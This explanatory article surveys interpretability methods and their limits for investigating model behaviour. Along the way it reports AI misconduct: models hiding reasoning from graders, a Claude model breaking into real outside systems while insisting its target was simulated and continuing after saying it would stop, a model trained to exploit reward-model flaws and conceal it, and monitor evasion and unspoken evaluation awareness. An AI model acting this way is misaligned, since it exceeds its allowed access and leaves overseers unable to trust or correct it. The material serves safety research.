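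The estimate is rough because the tests were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, so there were too few failures to locate the limit of its ability. The fitted curve gave 150 minutes. When the researchers added ten imaginary tests lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, the result fell to 19 minutes. Removing the tests on which its scores hardly varied gave 9 minutes. One commenter thought the imaginary tests were unjustified and concluded only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes, still well above the earlier figure.

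In the same work, researchers added 500 tokens, the numbers from 1 to 500, to the end of each competition maths problem. Astra's accuracy rose from 77% to about 89%. The added text contained no information about the problems, so the model presumably used the extra positions to compute. An analysis that skips uninformative text could therefore miss part of the reasoning.

According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's system card for the model describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its written reasoning, compared with previous models. In its safety overview, OpenAI adds that Astra-class models could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding that comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. OpenAI has seen no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking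 text, and suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributes the change to a new technique that also improved the model's performance. If, as some commentators believe, the technique runs activations through the same layers more than once, an attribution graph would need a separate set of nodes for each pass, which would make the graph deeper and add more error nodes.

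A model's written reasoning can also omit what an investigator most wants to know. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, reasoned internally about hiding its actions from the grader but wrote nothing about this in its scratchpad, so researchers could only have learned of it from the model's activations.

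### Interpretability in incident investigations

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error left it open. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions and repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model's internal state matched this description.

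Investigators found the incidents by reading text, not activations. An automated scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three, and investigators later found the fourth in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found no other cases as severe. They used interpretability tools only to study a few runs. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) translate an activation into a paragraph of English. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Neither tool traces how one activation leads to another, and the assessment doesn't list attribution graphs among its methods.

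| Evidence from the Mythos 5 run | Result |
|---|---|
| Tool results that the model's reasoning clearly labelled as signs of the real internet | About 1% |
| The same results judged real by fresh copies of the model, one at a time | 79% |
| Actions described as simulated where the NLA indicated "this is real" | 44 of 234 (19%) |
| Positions in sentences about a simulation where the T-lens showed uncertainty words | 11.6%, against 8.2% in a matched control |
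| Answers to investigators' questions with a stable NLA signal of rationalisation | 103 of 2,430 (4%) |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence of biased reasoning, and they did not require looking inside the model. They show that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but read it differently in the context of its own earlier work. The internal tools gave weaker evidence. The gap between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the NLA would produce such phrases for a model that really believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic also points out that the rationalisation signal could be harmless. A model arguing that its surroundings are simulated is building a justification, so an NLA that describes its activations this way may only be describing the text.

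The same tools gave weaker evidence on another run, by an unreleased research model. When investigators asked whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA gave a stable signal of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But even if the signal were equally common there, at one in 21, a few dozen such answers could easily contain none.

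Anthropic considers the internal evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive by itself but "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. NLAs can produce made-up content, and the T-lens scores only single words. Anthropic was less cautious in the Mythos 5 system card, published in June, where it wrote that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive. The two claims differ, since a model can represent an action as forbidden without representing its target as real.

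### What resampling added

Anthropic also resampled parts of the runs after editing them. Investigators changed the tool result just before Mythos 5 committed to its most harmful plan, making it more obvious that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted stayed near 45%. When a line stated unambiguously that the target was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead with the original plan, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to carry it out. So the model's written doubts had little influence on its actions at this point, which investigators could not have established by reading the original transcript.

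The model's own recent actions weakened the effect of a reminder about which systems were in scope. When investigators inserted the reminder at the end of the text, the model stopped 90% of the time. With one, two or three of the model's own turns after it, the figure fell to 55%, 45% and 40%. An explanation of a single next token would treat those turns as ordinary input, even though they result from the model's earlier choices.

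Investigators also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it said yes in up to about 88% of answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and after the first compaction it fell to almost zero. After the second compaction, around action 1,690, it jumped to about 40%. Anthropic doesn't explain the jump. The summary probably dropped some of the text in which the model had argued that it was in a simulation, but testing this would require comparing the text and activations before and after the compaction.

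Short continuations are poor evidence about a long run. The research model stopped its attack on its own after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic resampled up to ten actions from that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5% of cases, so the original outcome may have been lucky. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If its choices are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

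Resampling from every action in a long agent run would be impractical. For a 20-hour run of 1,881 actions, 100 continuations from each action would take about 1.9 million hours of model time. Anthropic instead resampled from a few chosen points and had another Claude model invent the tool results, which may differ from what the real systems would have returned. Language models also did most of the grading, and the investigators couldn't check every verdict by hand.

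### What an adequate explanation would contain

An explanation of a run lasting hours would have to identify the points where the run could have gone differently and give the probability of each alternative. Researchers can estimate these probabilities by resampling, which means generating new continuations from a given point. The continuations would have to be long enough to reveal the consequences, because a choice that makes no difference for ten actions may decide the outcome after a thousand. Resampling works for a few points that an investigator already suspects are important, but nobody has a way to find all of them without a lot of computation.

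At each such point, the explanation would have to trace the decision back to particular passages and identify the source of each. If a passage came from a tool result or an instruction, the tracing can stop there. If the model wrote the passage, the tracing has to continue back to the point where it did so, including through any summary that replaced the original text. In the Mythos 5 run, this would mean tracing the claim of a simulation back to the instructions and checking at each step whether the claim influenced the next action or merely accompanied it.

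The explanation would also have to include what the model computed but never wrote. That requires recording the activations at the important tokens. Tools like the NLA can suggest that a doubt was present, but not whether it affected anything. To test its effect, investigators would have to change the doubt inside the model, predict what the model would do over many later actions, and compare the prediction with what happened. The published assessment reports experiments that changed the text, but none that changed the activations.

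Finally, the explanation would have to state how much of the run it leaves out. An attribution graph marks its gaps with error nodes, but a list of decisive moments has no equivalent. An investigator who examined 20 of 1,881 actions and found no sign of deception would have learned little about the other 1,861, unless there was independent evidence that they didn't matter.

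## Can explanations of single prompts be combined into an account of the whole model?

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, and the model may use different parts to do the same task on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The latents in larger dictionaries were more specialised.

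Graphs also leave out inactive latents. Haiku has latents that lead it to say it can't answer, and latents for well-known people suppress them. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits these suppressed latents, so the researchers found them by comparing that question with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

A global account would describe the model's components and connections in a way that holds for every input, including untraced prompts. Researchers have tried to read such an account from the weights and to assemble one from explanations of many prompts.

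### Reading connections from the weights

When transcoders stand in for the MLP blocks, part of the influence of latent s on a later latent t is the same on every prompt, apart from how active s is. This part is called a virtual weight:

V = Σ d_s(ℓ) · e_t

This is the formula for an arrow in an attribution graph without the activation of s and the effect of attention. As before, d_s(ℓ) is what s writes at layer ℓ and e_t is the direction t reads. On a given prompt, s adds its activation times V to the input of t, plus a contribution through attention heads that depends on where they attend. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses cross-layer transcoder weights this way to find global circuits in image models, partly because running attribution over a large dataset takes a lot of computation.

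The trouble is that latents share a limited number of dimensions. Their directions overlap, and each overlap creates a weight. Suppose there are only two dimensions, and a latent for "this text is in Finnish" reads the direction (0.6, 0.8):

| Earlier latent | Direction it writes | Virtual weight to "Finnish text" |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish word | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |
| Letter "ä" | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.6 |
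| Chess | (1, 0) | 0.6 |

The connection from "chess" is an accident of geometry. If the Finnish latent activates only when its input exceeds 0.7, an English passage about chess, which contributes 0.6, does not activate it. The connection from "ä" has the same weight but is useful. A doubtful Finnish word might contribute only 0.5, and an "ä" would raise the total to 1.1. Nothing in the weights distinguishes the two connections. The one from "chess" could even cause a mistake if a chess passage contains a word that looks slightly Finnish.

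Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They write that the main reason for studying attribution graphs, which include only latents active on the prompt, was to avoid these weights, and that the weights may be the fundamental bottleneck for global analysis. Removing each connection in turn and measuring the loss would identify interference weights, but 30 million latents form about 450 trillion pairs.

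Ameisen and colleagues saw signs of interference in their 18-layer model. They took 1,000 latents and checked, over about 150 million tokens, which of their connections joined latents that were ever active together. Even among the very largest positive weights, a significant share joined latents that never were. Their correction multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how active s is when t is active:

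corrected V = V · E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here E is the average over many tokens. If "ä" is active at strength 1 on half of the tokens where the Finnish latent is active, its corrected weight is 0.3, while the weight from "chess" falls to zero. The correction made many more connections interpretable, but it handles inhibition badly. For example, an "Estonian text" latent with a weight of −5 might keep the Finnish latent inactive on Estonian text. Since the two would never be active together, the correction would erase the connection. Some extremely small weights also became large after correction, so the result depends heavily on the dataset.

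Restricting the topic to addition worked better. They ran 10,000 prompts covering every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the latents active on at least 10 of them, which left 2,931 in the 18-layer model. Most connections among these made sense. In Haiku, for example, latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed latents for saying a number that ends in 5. Outside such narrow domains, they mostly found global connections hard to understand.

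### Interference in a trained model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured interference in a real one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Written out as direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs, the model has about 331 million virtual weights.

They scored each weight by how much it changes the model's predictions:

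effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Here, *a* is the list of amounts the weight adds to the logit of each possible next token, and Varₚ is their variance under the model's own probabilities. A weight that raises only the logit of a very unlikely token scores close to zero. They also measured helpfulness, the rise in loss when they remove the weight.

The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make predictions worse. However, other parts of the model outweigh it, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the best connections from "IN".

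Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, 17 times the model's parameter count. From a sample of 7,765 weights, the researchers estimated that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%. They doubt that a better filter would help much and suspect that the model should be described in different units, such as groups of tokens from one language. Interference is therefore only part of the problem, because even a one-layer model has too many useful connections.

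### Merging many prompts

The alternative is to find the circuit for each of many prompts and combine the results. How researchers combine them affects what they find. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) scores latents on several phrasings of the same fact and pools the scores with a power mean:

pooled score = ( (s₁^ρ + … + sₘ^ρ) / m )^(1/ρ)

Suppose one latent scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the others. An ordinary average gives both a score of 1. A power mean with exponent ρ = ½ gives them 1 and 0.25, so the latent that recurs ranks higher. With ρ = 2, the scores are 1 and 2, so the latent with a single strong response ranks higher.

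In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested merged circuits in five models with up to about four billion parameters. For each of six tasks, including addition and school science questions, they traced 1,000 prompts and selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect on each prompt. The merged circuit contained the units selected for at least half of the prompts. They then removed this circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

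| With one tracing method | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that recurs in the merged circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole blocks recur from prompt to prompt, but mostly because every task uses the same blocks. Of the 17 components that all six tasks shared in Llama 3.2 3B, 14 were MLP blocks. Neuron circuits are specific to a task, but a circuit merged across prompts contains almost none of the neurons used on any one prompt. SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons.

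The 3.9% may understate how much the prompts have in common, because different neurons can play the same role on different prompts. *ADAG* accounts for this by tracing a set of prompts, grouping units with similar roles and having a language model describe each group.

Merging circuits can also combine different mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition prompts with prompts that listed which object was in which box and then asked what one of the boxes held. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 is the intact model's score. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The merged circuit was largely two separate mechanisms, but one could not tell this from its good scores.

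Circuits can also fail to transfer between variants of the same task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, and tested it on 200 held-out prompts from another variant. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list scored 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the model had to retrieve the eighth. A merged circuit can work well on new prompts of the same kind but fail when the question changes slightly.

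One remedy is to group prompts by the connections they use before merging their circuits. This separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other, but in the remaining pairs it did not consistently separate the circuits better than random grouping did. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced prompts one at a time on the "Mary and John" task, where the model must name the person receiving something. The circuits fell into clear clusters, which depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M.

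All of these studies begin with a chosen task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) argues that no such method gives a global account of what a model contains. It instead examines what each weight does, including weights that belong to no named circuit. This approach requires a model trained to have very few nonzero weights, which takes far more compute than an ordinary model.

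### Formal tests

Faithfulness scores are averages, so a circuit can score well and still be wrong about unusual prompts. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) describes it as a formal framework for checking whether an interpretation matches the true causal relationships in a model.

Researchers write the interpretation as a small program and match each of its variables to a part of the network. Suppose the program for a + b + c first computes S = a + b and then adds c. Researchers run the model on 2 + 3 + 4, but replace the activation of the part matched to S with its activation from a run on 5 + 1 + 7. If the interpretation is right, the model should now answer 6 + 4 = 10. An informal test of this kind replaced "Texas" latents with "California" ones, which made Haiku answer "Sacramento".

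The match is exact only if the swap works for every pair of inputs. Even with single digits there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, so for larger problems researchers usually test a sample. Naseem lists the heavy computation and the need for a formal hypothesis as the main limitations. Passing the test also gives no evidence about anything the program leaves out.

A proof can establish a model's performance without sampling inputs. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues used mechanistic explanations to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that output the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16.8 million possible lists. The simplest proof is to run the model on all of them, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the model works.

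A shorter proof can use the explanation that the attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof can then check combinations of, say, three numbers (only 262,144 in total) instead of whole lists, and assume the worst about the rest. The worst cases may never occur together, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the real one. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

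The main obstacle to proving the small model's accuracy was the accumulation of small errors with no pattern. A hundred errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that uses only their size must allow for a total of 1. Calculating each error exactly would tighten the bound but lengthen the proof. Interference weights would force the same choice between a tight bound and a short proof on a much larger scale. Checking every input is impossible for a language model, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens. Measuring accuracy also requires a definition of the right answer, which is easy to give for the largest of four numbers but very hard for most of what people ask chatbots.

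### Are circuits real units?

Some researchers doubt that each task has a single circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two searches of GPT-2 for a circuit that does the "Mary and John" task with every other connection set to zero. The second search penalized reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With either circuit, the model always scored the right name above the wrong one. The researchers also found a circuit of just three connections, but none of the three was indispensable, because for each one they could find another good circuit that left it out.

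The paper's own results make it doubtful that the two large circuits are independent, however. Removing the first circuit and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit does the task only when the rest of the model is switched off. The test is also lenient, since a circuit passes by ranking one name above another.

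Li and Subramani give a simpler reason for doubt. When they applied two standard tracing methods to the same task, the resulting circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. When they applied one of those methods to two different tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. The circuit therefore depended more on the method than on the task.

Chen and colleagues think each circuit is a valid way for the model to do the task, but not the only one. Li and Subramani suggest that sharing components across tasks may help models generalise, and that a circuit might be better defined as a fuzzy set of parts that varies with the input. Other work suggests that some parts stay the same across prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares graphs from 100 prompts for each of several concepts, such as toxicity, and finds that they differ at the periphery but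 share a small set of predictive latents. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that some attention heads produce the same output whether a prompt gives instructions or examples.

The behaviour of a whole model may not be obvious even when its parts are well defined. Turner and colleagues' one-layer model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but none of its three main paths ranks "E" first. The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model outputs "E" because it is the only token that all three paths score fairly highly, so knowing each path's top token would not be enough to predict the answer.

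In this case the paths add up, so anyone with all the scores can calculate the result. Addition in Haiku is similar. For 36 + 59, some latents indicate a total of about 92 and others a last digit of 5, and together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the latents for a final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected from the same reasoning.

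## Can people understand explanations of this size?

Even an explanation of how a model predicts a single token can be too large for a person to read. Pruning can cut an attribution graph from millions of arrows to tens of thousands, but a person who spent ten seconds on each of 20,000 arrows would still need 56 hours.

### Hours per graph

Trained researchers are much faster than this because they look for the main paths and skip the rest. Lindsey and colleagues report that researchers can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours, though testing it on the model takes longer. When Anthropic announced this work in 2025, it estimated that the effort took a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words.

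At three hours each, a thousand such prompts would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and eight months of full-time work for one person. This assumes that every graph leads to a useful explanation, but the researchers gained satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, a thousand useful explanations would take about 4,000 attempts. If the person spent an hour on each of the 3,000 failures before giving up, the total would double to 6,000 hours.

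Each graph also explains only one token of output, so a 1,000-token reply would need 1,000 graphs. Some of the labelling would carry over, because the same latents are often active on neighbouring tokens. But the people in these estimates had built the method and its viewing software themselves, so a newcomer would be slower.

### What a readable summary leaves out

When Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt from 236 nodes to 27 in three steps, its completeness score fell from 0.87 to 0.58. The first 99 nodes removed lowered the score by about 0.0004 each, and the last 28 removed lowered it by about 0.0043 each. A few nodes thus account for much of the influence, and many small causes account for the rest. A person can understand a graph of 27 nodes, but it leaves out most of those small causes.

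Researchers shorten the graph further by grouping latents by hand. In another acronym graph, three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so they treat the three as one unit. They tried to automate the grouping with methods such as clustering, but none produced all the groups they needed. Some groups also contain latents that fit poorly. One group in a graph about Michael Jordan includes a latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

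The labels can also be wrong. Researchers can check labels unusually strictly for addition by plotting a latent's activity on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they did, they found numerous mistakes in labels they had written from text examples alone. For instance, they had labeled one latent "any sum ending in 5", but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be much worse for subjects like refusal, where nobody can list all the inputs.

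Published diagrams also omit latents that the researchers consider boring, such as those that represent the fact that the prompt is a maths problem, even though the model needs them to answer. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that one could omit any latent that is active on every prompt in a family. This rule could hide what a safety researcher is looking for. For example, Sam Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. They added invented documents to its training text that described 52 such flaws, including a fondness for chocolate in recipes, and trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. Lindsey and colleagues found a latent for these flaws that was active on all 100 short chat prompts they tried, whatever the topic, so applying the rule to those prompts would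 have omitted it. On the same texts without chat formatting, the latent was active once.

### Do explanations help a reader predict the model?

A direct test of understanding would show people an explanation, ask them how the model will respond to a changed prompt, and compare their answers with those of people who saw only the original prompt. Ameisen and colleagues did not run such a test. They let readers judge whether their groupings make sense, and wrote that they still rely heavily on subjective judgement of how interpretable the parts are. Their interventions test predictions, but those predictions come from researchers who have already studied the graph for hours.

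Such tests are easier to run with language models as the readers. In the neuron study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model could predict from short descriptions when a neuron would be active, but describing one neuron is far easier than explaining how hundreds of nodes interact.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests AI agents on whole circuits. Each agent received a circuit that researchers had already isolated, with example inputs and outputs. It had to assign every component a role, such as "indicator" for an MLP block or "aggregator" for an attention head, and then work out what task the circuit performs. The agents produced useful explanations, but no language model was consistently the best.

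High scores on famous circuits may be misleading, because an agent can recall the roles that researchers have published instead of working them out. The paper recommends using agents to stress-test existing analyses and look for mechanisms that people missed. This is a more modest job than replacing the human reader, and it doesn't include finding and pruning the circuit. In early 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found automatic labels for individual latents less reliable than human ones, though language models have improved greatly since.

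### Turning an activation into text

Other researchers skip the circuit and train a language model to read activations directly. The outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are still complex, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out in announcing a tool that produces ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) rebuilds an activation x, as an SAE does, but it has a written description z in the middle instead of a list of latents:

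z = V(x)

x̂ = R(z)

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The verbalizer (V) and the reconstructor (R) both begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads only the description and outputs a vector.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a token. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. After this initial training, the pair explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

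Reinforcement learning then improves the match by favouring the verbalizer's descriptions that let the reconstructor come closest to the original activation, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The finished NLAs for three Claude models explain 60% to 80% of the variance.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, the verbalizer sometimes drifted into garbled text while the match kept improving. The two models could also develop a private code inside ordinary-looking prose. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. This made the match only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

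### Plausible but false statements

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the text. Scores rose during training, but sometimes only a little, as when the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that read the original text would probably also do well on all five, so the tests don't show that an NLA gives readers anything they couldn't get from the prompt.

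Many of the specific statements in the descriptions are false. For example, the NLA's description of a text about Korean history included a false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes figures for Opus 4.6 in which 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read for themes and give more weight to claims that recur on several neighbouring tokens, since these are more often true. Deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true.

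The robustness post describes a harsher test on Qwen2.5-7B, in which Claude was asked to write false descriptions for the warm start. The usual reinforcement learning followed.

| Warm start | Variance explained after the warm start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 61% | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
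| Deliberately false descriptions | 33% | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training to reconstruct activations even made the normal NLA less truthful. Good reconstruction is therefore almost no evidence that an NLA's text is true.

One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, and the paragraph about the last token accounts for most of the variance explained. An NLA trained to write only that paragraph explained 67% of the variance. In other cases, training did correct the warm start. When the authors had Claude add a line calling for the destruction of Carthage to every description, reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, presumably because it used up space without helping the reconstructor.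 These experiments used a small, dated model and a fifth of the usual training documents, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. But that NLA also explains less of the variance (61%), so there too, higher accuracy doesn't come with more variance explained.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

NLAs have been most convincing when they led to something researchers could check elsewhere. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. For one prompt that got a Russian reply, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they searched the training data and found such examples.

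In another case, they gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions quickly suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied on its own answer. Testing this with an attribution graph gave supporting evidence, since latents for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem and outweighed the tool's result.

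The researchers also had an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for the hidden goal in the Haiku version that Marks and colleagues had trained. With an NLA, the agent could identify the goal without access to the training data. When it used an SAE, it found latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. It did not help when the agent could search only the pretraining text, where the agent usually found the invented documents almost at once. Nor did the NLA help the agent find significantly more of the habits.

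This test was also favourable because earlier work had already found the relevant latent just before the model's midpoint, so the researchers trained the NLA there. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model did not mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

### Asking questions of an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a general version, which is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. It is trained on conversations with known answers, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text before or after an activation. The tests included models that had been trained further, whose activations the oracle had never seen. More specialised systems include one that researchers at Transluce trained to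 describe what a model believes about its user.

An oracle can answer a researcher's exact question, whereas an NLA may never mention the subject. But the question can also suggest the answer. If a researcher asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle can guess yes. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian without any such hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle why a model had given a particular answer about electronic locks, its answer was a made-up theory about memorable brand names.

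In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment, and put the question in both orders in case the oracle favoured the option it had read last. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) addresses the deeper problem that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, as anyone with the transcript could. The oracle would then score well without reporting anything about the model's own computation. The paper proposes partial remedies, such as better conversation data and activations from several layers and tokens. An oracle's failure to mention a concept also doesn't prove that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and the oracle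 being able to put it into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

### Is a translation a mechanistic explanation?

A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a computation and how they interact. An NLA does neither, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call its verbalizer a black box. Nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given sentence. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain, which an SAE or a linear probe is too simple to do.

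Researchers can still get causal evidence from an NLA by editing its text. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the represented reward influenced the answer, but it doesn't show any of the steps in between.

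The NLA paper describes work by Huang and colleagues, who tried to combine the approaches by passing the activation through a learned set of sparse concepts before a language model answers questions about it, so that the answer has to rest on concepts a person could inspect. Fully verbal methods may also miss information that a model cannot put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, may be unable to describe the trigger even when mechanistic techniques can detect it.

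### Who checks the AI reader?

An NLA makes each activation readable, but its descriptions are far longer than the original transcript. At about 500 tokens per activation, a 10,000-token transcript produces 5 million tokens of description for a single layer. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read them, so other language models do most of the reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these models on samples. Two of them graded 22 of the hidden-goal audit reports by hand and adjusted the AI grader's instructions until it matched their judgement, so its agreement with them on those reports was not an independent test.

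The researchers had a better check on the grader that looked for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model represents its situation as a test. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 97%. Its errors could still add up, because the researchers counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description that pointed to a test. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, this rule would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts. In practice, it flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so false alarms must be rare on that kind of text.

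By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The researchers could look up a faulty training example, but they have no record of what a model believes to check this result against, so they tested whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on evaluations than on ordinary use, it rose and fell when they steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, and it fell or stayed the same when they made prompts more realistic.

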